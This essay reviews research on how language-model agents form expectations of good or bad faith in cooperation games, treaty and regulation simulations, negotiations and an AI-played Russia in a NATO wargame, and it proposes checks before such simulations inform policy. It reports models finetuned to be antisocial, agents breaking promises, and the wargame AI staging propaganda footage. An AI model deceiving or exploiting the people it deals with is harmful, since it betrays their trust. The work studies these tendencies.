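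Records had less effect on how the models interpreted requests. Before some requests, Kumar and colleagues showed the models five earlier ones from the same user, written with either a helpful or an exploitative purpose. When requests were ambiguous, an exploitative history led the original model to attribute negative intent more often than a helpful history did, by 9 percentage points. The difference was zero in the antisocial models and 26 to 29 points in the other three finetuned versions. The antisocial models already attributed negative intent to almost every ambiguous request, so an exploitative history had little room to raise the rate, but a helpful history could have lowered it and did not.

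A model can also distrust one party because of its record without becoming suspicious of everyone. Chang and colleagues publish part of a stag hunt between three copies of gpt-oss-120b, in which each player makes a separate choice for each partner. One player promised to hunt stag and then hunted hare. In the next round, it announced that it would hunt hare again. The player it had let down hunted hare with that partner but kept hunting stag with the third player, which had kept its promise.

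### Reminders and "what if everybody did that?"

Chang and colleagues tried to protect cooperative models from the influence of malicious ones. Before the game, they had a model answer yes or no to statements about traits such as agreeableness. They counted a trait as core if the model agreed with at least 85 per cent of the statements for it. During the game, they repeated the model's original instructions and added a statement expressing one of its core traits, for example that it is important to treat others with kindness and respect.

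The best test placed a default player with one benevolent and one malicious player. The table shows the change in Llama 3.3 70B's answers over the game, in percentage points.

| Trait | No reminder | Instructions repeated | Instructions and trait reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | −32 | −46 | −6 |
| Machiavellianism | +36 | +45 | +4 |
| Psychopathy | +35 | +46 | +1 |

Repeating the instructions alone worsened the results, perhaps because the instructions call the model a "competitive game player". Adding the reminder gave better results than repetition alone in 33 of 40 comparisons across the four models. But the reminders came from the same bank of statements as the questions, so part of the improvement may be the model agreeing with something it had just read.

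The study didn't measure the players' expectations of each other. A reminder to be kind doesn't change the payoffs or show whether the malicious player will keep its promises, so if it changes a player's behaviour, it probably does so by changing the player's goals. A player that became kinder without getting better at recognising deceit could be easier to exploit, but in three of the four models, the default players with trait reminders won more often than those with repeated instructions.

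Universalisation means asking an agent "what if everybody did that?", which directs its attention to the consequences of a general practice. In the fishery, an agent might think that taking 12 tons instead of 10 would do no harm. If all five agents took 12 tons every month, the lake would fall to 80 tons, then 40, and would be empty in the third month. If only one did and the others kept taking 10, the lake would be empty in the fifth month.

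The question doesn't change the payoffs, and it shouldn't change the agent's forecast, because imagining that everyone overfishes is not evidence that they will. It gives an agent a reason to take less if the agent cares about the group or about following rules that everyone could follow, but not if it cares only about its own income, unless it thinks the others will copy it. An experiment on universalisation should therefore ask the agent to forecast the others' catches with and without the question. If the forecasts stayed the same while the agent's own catch fell, the question would have changed its priorities and not its view of the others.

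### Contracts, mediators and reputations

Another approach is to change the rules so that even a selfish agent has reason to cooperate. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several such rule changes in *CoopEval*, using six model configurations and four games, including a prisoner's dilemma, a trust game and a public goods game. They told each agent to maximise its own points. Without the rule changes, the newer models nearly always defected, and only the older GPT-4o often cooperated.

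With repetition, the agents kept playing the same partner, with an 80 per cent chance of another round after each one. With reputation, they met new partners and saw those partners' past moves. In a fuller version, they also saw how the partners' earlier partners had behaved. With mediation, an agent could let a third party choose its move according to published rules. With contracts, agents could agree on payments that depended on what each of them did. The agents proposed and voted on both the mediators' rules and the contracts.

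The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

| Arrangement | All models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | not calculated |
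| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts and mediation work mainly through incentives. In this prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner 0. Suppose a contract makes a lone defector pay its partner 1.5. Cooperating then earns an agent 2 instead of 1.5 if its partner cooperates, and 1.5 instead of 1 if its partner defects, so it is the better choice whatever the agent expects its partner to do.

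A mediator can have a similar effect by cooperating for both players if both delegate to it and defecting for a player who delegates alone. Delegating then earns 2 instead of 1 if the partner also delegates, and the same as defecting if the partner doesn't, so an agent loses nothing by delegating even if it expects its partner to defect.

In a repeated game, an agent's best strategy can depend on what it expects of its partner. With an 80 per cent chance of continuing after each round, a game lasts five rounds on average. If the partner either plays tit-for-tat or always defects, an agent that plays tit-for-tat can expect 10 points against a tit-for-tat partner and 4 against a defector, while an agent that always defects can expect 7 and 5. Tit-for-tat is better if the chance of meeting a reciprocating partner is above 25 per cent, so an agent that believes the chance is lower will still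 defect.

The agents' explanations fit this distinction. Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify the written reasoning. Under every arrangement, the agents most often explained their cooperation by citing their own payoff and equilibrium play. They also often cited trust and influence over the other player under repetition and reputation, but hardly ever under contracts and mediation, so the success of contracts is not evidence that the models came to think better of each other.

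Expectations still matter when a contract needs everyone's consent. Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium under each arrangement, given enough repetition or information where needed, but that it is also an equilibrium for everyone to reject the contract and defect. In practice, the agents unanimously approved at least one proposal 70 to 90 per cent of the time in most combinations of game and arrangement.

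Reputation should change both expectations and incentives, because an agent learns about its partner and knows that later partners will learn about it. But it worked poorly. Uncertainty about the other players appeared in 58 per cent of the explanations, and the fuller record led to less cooperation than the simpler one. Agents cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. This may partly reflect a general decline in cooperation over the rounds, since partners lack a record only at the start. Even so, agents trusted partners with good records less than they should have. The ability to send messages is harder to classify, because it reduced war in Chupilkin's game before anyone had received a message.

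### How much trust would be right?

These changes should be judged by more than whether they make models more trusting. After ten exploitative exchanges, the prosocial Qwen models still sent a person $4.3. Kumar and colleagues caution that a transfer alone doesn't prove misplaced trust, because the sender may just be generous. But a company that asked such a model to handle its funds would lose money either way.

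This result is stranger because both the prosocial and the antisocial models sent nothing after only three exploitative exchanges. If exploiters return little in 90 per cent of exchanges and honest partners do so in 20 per cent, each poor return multiplies the odds that the partner is an exploiter by 4.5. After three poor returns, an agent that initially thought one partner in ten was an exploiter would be 91 per cent sure, while one that initially thought one in a thousand was would be only 8 per cent sure. After ten, both would be more than 99.9 per cent sure.

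Different priors should therefore matter most after three exchanges and hardly at all after ten, but the models agreed after three and diverged after ten. A high good-faith prior can't explain the $4.3 if the model was updating sensibly. Either it used the longer record badly or it gave money despite expecting the recipient to keep it.

A model's prior is well calibrated if, among strangers it gives a 70 per cent chance of keeping their word, about 70 per cent keep it. Checking this requires a suitable comparison group, because the honesty of people asking for help with a lesson plan is little evidence of the honesty of governments offering inspections. Published text may also be a poor guide to how often people act in good faith, since people write more about fraud and betrayal than about kept promises. In an exploratory survey by Kumar and colleagues, five frontier models all named legitimate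 self-advancement as the most common motive of AI users. That is an expectation of self-interest, not bad faith, but nobody has good figures on users' motives to check it against.

The prior must also have the right strength. The antisocial models' view of ambiguous requests was too strong, because five helpful requests from the same user did not soften it. A model with too weak a prior would draw a firm conclusion from one bad exchange or one friendly message. To test a prior's strength, researchers need the model's forecasts after different amounts of good and bad evidence from parties whose later conduct can be observed.

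Even a calibrated agent should sometimes refuse to rely on a party that is probably sincere. Suppose a government would gain 1 by lifting sanctions on a sincere neighbour and lose 9 by lifting them on an insincere one. It should lift them only if the chance of sincerity is above 90 per cent. An agent that correctly puts the chance at 82 per cent should ask for stronger inspections first. Training it to expect more sincerity would make both its forecast and its decision worse.

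## What does this mean for models used as simulated stakeholders?

When models stand in for governments or firms, a small error in what they expect of each other can reverse the result. Suppose ten states are considering a treaty. A state that complies loses 1 point, but gains 2 if at least eight of the other nine also comply. A state that stays out neither loses nor gains points.

If each state thinks each of the others will comply with probability 0.9, independently, then the chance that at least eight of the other nine comply is 9 × 0.9⁸ × 0.1 + 0.9⁹, or 0.77. Complying then gains a state about half a point on average, so all ten comply. If the probability is 0.7 instead, that chance falls to 0.20, complying loses a state about 0.6 points on average, and nobody complies.

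Each state switches between complying and not complying when its expectation that others will comply is about 0.82, so a model that starts at 0.83 predicts full compliance and one that starts at 0.81 predicts none. The simulation can't show which model is right, because each starting expectation produces the outcome that confirms it. If the same model plays all ten states, they all share its error, so the error doesn't average out.

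### Would people trust regulated AI?

*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) simulates a policy question with agents that have role labels but no personalities. A user decides whether to adopt an AI system, a developer decides whether to follow safety rules, and a regulator decides whether to enforce them. In each game, the same model plays all three roles, either GPT-4o or Mistral Large. The agents can't exchange messages.

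In one version, the user either trusted the system or didn't. In another, the user could make its trust conditional on the regulator's public reputation. In single-round games, this option made GPT-4o's agents more trusting and more compliant. Mistral's users mostly refused to trust, and its developers and regulators mostly defected. A government testing whether publishing its regulator's record would build trust would therefore have reached opposite conclusions depending on which of the two models it used.

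The refusals may have causes other than low expectations of developers. In the version without conditional trust, the user gets 4 from a safe system and 0 from refusing. An unsafe system gives −0.4 in some games and 0.8 in others. When it gives −0.4, a user who wants points should adopt the system if the developer has more than a 9 per cent chance of complying (0.4 / 4.4). When it gives 0.8, adopting is better whatever the developer does. Yet GPT-4o's users tended to refuse even in the 0.8 games if enforcement was expensive. They may have misread the payoffs or cared about something besides points, but distrusting the developer wouldn't make refusing the higher-scoring choice.

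Buscemi and colleagues suggest that the models' default personality may be "pessimistic", and leave open whether this comes from the training data. They recorded the agents' actions but not their expectations. They also suspect that GPT-4o's caution reflects real reports about how far people trust AI. If so, the labels "user", "developer" and "regulator" introduced expectations that weren't in the payoffs. Running the same games with the labels "Player A", "Player B" and "Player C" would help test this.

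The models also produced different patterns over time. In ten-round games, the developers and regulators played by GPT-4o started out cooperative and became less so, while the users it played showed little trust throughout. With Mistral, trust and cooperation fell at first and then recovered.

Adding more stakeholders makes refusals harder to interpret. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir et al., 2025) adds commentators who advise the user. A commentator can pay to investigate the developer or the regulator, or save the money and risk giving bad advice. A user who ignores the advice may distrust the developer, the regulator or the commentator, so the simulation would need to record what the user expects of each.

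### Greenland and the risk of relying on one provider

In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) had eight models play the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in a dispute over American attempts to acquire Greenland. In each of five rounds, every player chose one of eight actions, such as making an offer, appealing to an institution, applying economic pressure or taking a military posture. In the English-language games, the share of escalatory actions ranged from 8.4 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 to 31.7 per cent for Kimi K2.6.

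Adl and Williams warn that an advisory system built entirely on one provider's models "concentrates one geopolitical prior", and they recommend using a mixture. The differences between models make this sensible advice, but the prior they measured is how much weight each model puts on its own gain, reciprocity, equality, norms and keeping its commitments, rather than whether it expects good faith. They estimated these weights from the models' choices, using a formula that includes what a counterpart has just done but not what the model expects the counterpart to do next.

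Suppose a model playing Denmark sends ships to Greenland because it expects an American landing. The formula can only attribute this to Denmark's values, perhaps as a weak regard for norms, even if the model acted only out of fear. The estimated weights also didn't predict behaviour well. All eight models met a condition that was supposed to favour cooperation, but Kimi, which met it by the widest margin, was the most escalatory.

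How the scenario was framed mattered almost as much as the choice of model. In English, 10.7 per cent of actions were escalatory in the baseline and 28.6 per cent when the prompt presented American acquisition as a real possibility. When the prompt stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination, the share was 10.9 per cent. All eight models became more escalatory under the acquisition framing, so using models from several providers would not have removed its effect.

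Another serious problem is that Adl and Williams classify 1,160 of their 3,615 game files as the output of a mock program, not of real calls to a model. These include 317 of the 2,572 English files, so even the English percentages are approximate. The paper's most striking claim is that the United States acquired Greenland peacefully in 58 games. But 49 of those games were in Danish or Chinese, and none of the Danish or Chinese files was classified as real, so the result is not a sound basis for judging whether a peaceful deal is available. The study also had no human players.

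### Negotiations that always end without a deal

*Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026) tested whether models negotiate as people plausibly would, rather than whether they negotiate well. An authority and four stakeholders bargained for up to 15 turns. Two scenarios were about limits on trading by banks, and one was about emergency electricity cuts. The agents had private objectives and red lines, and they knew that the authority would decide anything left unresolved.

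The authority nearly always did decide. All 135 runs with the models' reasoning modes switched on ended without agreement, but so did 179 of the 180 runs with them off, so the result can't be explained by reasoning alone. A ministry that relied on these runs might conclude that consultation was pointless and that it should impose the rule. Yet Andric cites research showing that when American agencies negotiate rules with the affected parties, about a third of proceedings reach full consensus.

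Agreement was possible in the simulation, since 141 of 180 runs ended in agreement when agents kept a short private notebook. The notebook had fields for the agent's own and others' concessions, the state of the talks, an assessment of the opponents and the open issues. In tests on a single Gemini model, private thinking without these fields did not help, nor did notebooks on other subjects. A ready-made summary of who had softened their position didn't help either, so the agents apparently had to write about the negotiation themselves.

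We can't tell whether the notebook changed what the agents expected of each other. One of its fields was about the opponents, but Andric didn't test that field separately or ask the agents for forecasts. The deadlock doesn't require bad faith, or even an expectation of it. In runs with simple hand-written programs instead of models, programs that conceded as time ran out reached agreement in 14 of 15 runs. Programs that conceded only after another had done so never reached agreement, even though a negotiator following that rule might keep every promise it made.

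Varied behaviour can hide this failure. In the electricity scenario, DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning took a different path in each of its 15 runs, and agents softened their positions in 93 per cent of them, but all 15 ended the same way. A researcher who read a few transcripts would probably find them lifelike and might not notice that the outcome was always the same.

### An AI plays Russia

The simulation closest to professional use is a wargame that the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran in November 2025. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes how 15 defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries faced a Russia played by a version of ChatGPT that was already old at the time. The simulated crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform, with a naval escort, in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard.

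The AI wasn't a default agent, because its prompt gave weights to Russian institutions, the greatest to Putin's regime, and penalised escalation that risked NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval or unrest at home. The attachés and four outside experts on Russia then judged whether the AI had behaved plausibly.

They recognised much of its conduct. When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI sent armed coast guard vessels, protested at the UN, banned Arctic crude exports, staged footage presenting the boarding as aggression, and began deniable underwater operations. This was bad faith by the AI's Russia, and it divided the NATO players over whether to keep pressing or hold back.

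But the experts found the AI too logical. It never made a nuclear threat or took a wildly disproportionate step. It also lacked the deep suspicion that they consider central to Russian strategy. They think this suspicion leads Moscow to read even well-meant Western acts as hostile. Wolfe attributes the caution partly to the penalty on escalation and partly to language models' training, which favours reasonable, consensus-style answers. The missing suspicion might have a similar source, since Wu and Shi found that models see less malice than people do in at least one kind of story. Without a run that left out the prompt's account of Russia, we can't separate the model's own tendencies from the designers' choices.

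This criticism also changes what counts as a good prior. An adviser should expect good faith about as often as people act in good faith, but a stand-in should expect it about as often as the person it represents does, even if that person is wrong. Suppose NATO sends an unarmed inspection team and means no harm. A well-calibrated adviser would say so, but a realistic simulated Kremlin might still treat the inspectors as spies, so a model with the most accurate view of NATO could be a poor choice to play Russia.

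Some players also felt that the AI kept up its pressure whatever NATO did. If so, the game couldn't show whether a conciliatory gesture would have calmed the crisis.

### Can these simulations inform policy?

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* that models are not yet dependable substitutes for people. They blame both the models, which have cultural and social biases and behave inconsistently over time, and simulation designs that oversimplify people's motives. In one study they cite, GPT-4's human-likeness rating fell from 51 per cent after three turns of conversation to 13.3 per cent after 20. They add that checking a policy simulation's predictions against a real policy is often too expensive or complicated.

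Some of their evidence is irrelevant. They mention that one model made less money than human traders and another diagnosed patients less accurately than doctors. These results show that the models did the job badly, but a model that trades badly might still imitate poor human traders well. Much of the evidence also comes from models that are now old, but newer models won't necessarily be better substitutes for people. Andric found the same deadlock with GPT-5.2, and cites studies in which post-training made models less like people and extra reasoning didn't close the gap. Another study he cites found that reasoning brought models closer to human thinking in one setting, so the trend isn't settled.

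Wolfe is more hopeful, arguing that an AI adversary can help people anticipate how a crisis might unfold if they understand its limits. Practitioners improved the Arctic exercise. The Latvian attaché pointed out that the maritime convention the AI cited for its "Scientific Safety Zone" doesn't provide for such zones. The AI also offered Poland better terms on gas shipments that Russia doesn't make. The designers could add the behaviours that the experts listed as missing.

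However, a practitioner such as an attaché can judge a Russian export ban plausible without knowing whether it would happen in 10 or 60 per cent of such crises. Both results of the treaty simulation are plausible too. Wolfe acknowledges that validating an AI adversary's accuracy is hard, and the judges in this exercise didn't compare the AI with a human team playing Russia.

I'd put the two positions together by asking what the simulation is for.

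A forecast needs the right probabilities, so the objections of Wang and colleagues are strongest here. A biased prior changes the answer and, as in the treaty, nothing in the simulation reveals the error. None of these four sets of experiments has shown that its results match real stakeholders' behavior, so none should be used to set the odds for an actual decision.

A simulation used for exploration only has to include the possibilities that matter, but a biased prior can hide some of them. Suppose a rival would reject a sincere offer in 10 per cent of cases. A team that ran an accurate simulation 29 times would have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one rejection. If the model's bias towards good faith lowered the rate to 1 per cent, the team would need 299 runs. It would be quicker to state in some of the prompts that the rival believes the offer is a trick. The team would learn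 what might follow from such a belief, but not how likely the belief is.

Training with a biased counterpart can teach bad habits. Suppose a negotiator loses 1 point by verifying a promise and 10 points by relying on a broken one. Verifying is worthwhile if the other side breaks more than 10 per cent of its promises. A trainee who practises with a model that breaks 2 per cent will learn not to verify. If real counterparts break 20 per cent, that habit loses an average of 2 points per promise, twice as much as verifying would.

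A suspicious counterpart does a different kind of harm if it treats every concession as a trick, because the trainee may learn that honest concessions never work. Trainers sometimes want an unusually difficult opponent, and that's fine if they say so and vary the opponents. The Arctic exercise wasn't meant to train the attachés, and nobody measured what habits they took away from it.

### Checking a simulation before relying on it

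The faults in these studies suggest a way to check a new simulation. Suppose a foreign ministry wants to use models to test the ten-state treaty. It should first run the game without personas, giving each agent only its role, the facts and the payoffs. The prompt shouldn't call the agents competitive or tell them to look for an equilibrium, since the environmental policy experiment showed how such instructions can end up in a supposed baseline. A second baseline with invented country names would show how much the real names affect the results. The ministry can then add the profiles its diplomats have written and see how the results change.

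The simulation should record what the agent expects before each move. For the treaty, the agent could forecast how likely each other state is to comply, and whether a state that failed to comply would be deceiving the others, openly putting its own interests first, or unable to do what it promised. Such forecasts are more useful than a general explanation. The AI in the Arctic game had to give a "Strategic Rationale", but it tended to describe what a move achieved rather than why it chose that move.

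The ministry should ask these questions in a separate copy of the conversation, because the answers can change how the agents play. Andric's notebook suggests that writing about a negotiation can have a large effect.

Next, the ministry should change the agents' objective and the description of the treaty, one at a time. It could tell the agents to maximise their own points in one set of runs and the group's total in another, and check whether the forecasts change along with compliance. It should also describe the treaty in several ways without changing the facts or payoffs. If a new description changes the result as much as the acquisition framing did in the Greenland game, the ministry should report the whole range of results.

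It should repeat the exercise with models from several providers, at first with one model playing all ten states. Starting with a mixed group would make the result hard to interpret. If five states expected compliance with probability 0.9 and five with probability 0.7, the first five would comply, the treaty would fail, and each of those five would lose 1, which resembles neither model's result when it plays all ten states. Agreement between models from different providers is encouraging but not conclusive, because they learn from much of the same text and could share an error.

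The most demanding step is to have people do the same tasks as the model. The ministry could give diplomats the same briefings, ask them for the same forecasts and have them play the same game. In the Arctic exercise, people played only NATO, so a human team should also have played Russia. Judges could then have rated the human and AI moves for Russia without knowing which were which. This comparison would show where the model departs from informed human judgement. If there isn't enough time for full games, collecting the diplomats' forecasts would still help.

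The comparison should cover how often each outcome occurs, not just whether individual moves look sensible. Andric offers a simple screen for cases without matching human data, though passing it doesn't show that the outcomes are realistic. If all 15 runs end the same way, the lower 95 per cent confidence bound on how often that outcome occurs is 15 / (15 + 3.84), or 0.80. No documented kind of negotiation between several parties always ends the same way, so a result that close to certainty should raise suspicion. The screen also applies to too much compromise. One model with the notebook compromised in 42 of 45 runs, and Andric rejects that as unrealistic too.

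Finally, the ministry should report how much the result changes when the prior changes. It can vary the prior by telling the agents how likely the others are to comply, or by giving them different records of past compliance. It then has to check that the agents' forecasts changed and that their choices changed accordingly, because Mannekote and colleagues found that models often don't act on beliefs supplied in the prompt. For the treaty, the calculation is simple enough to do by hand. The table shows the result if all ten states want to maximise their points and share the same expectation.

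| Other states that must comply | Probability at which complying breaks even | Result if all expect 0.7 | Result if all expect 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 0.50 | All comply | All comply |
| 6 of 9 | 0.61 | All comply | All comply |
| 7 of 9 | 0.71 | None comply | All comply |
| 8 of 9 | 0.82 | None comply | All comply |
| 9 of 9 | 0.93 | None comply | None comply |

If the models and diplomats all give probabilities between 0.7 and 0.9, the ministry doesn't need to choose one when the treaty requires five, six or nine of the other states. When the treaty requires seven or eight, the ministry should say that its forecast depends on a probability it hasn't been able to verify.

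It could also look for a rule that works at any prior, as a contract can in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a state gets its payment of 1 back whenever fewer than eight of the others comply. Complying then gains the state 1 if the treaty succeeds and costs it nothing if the treaty fails, provided whoever holds the money returns it.
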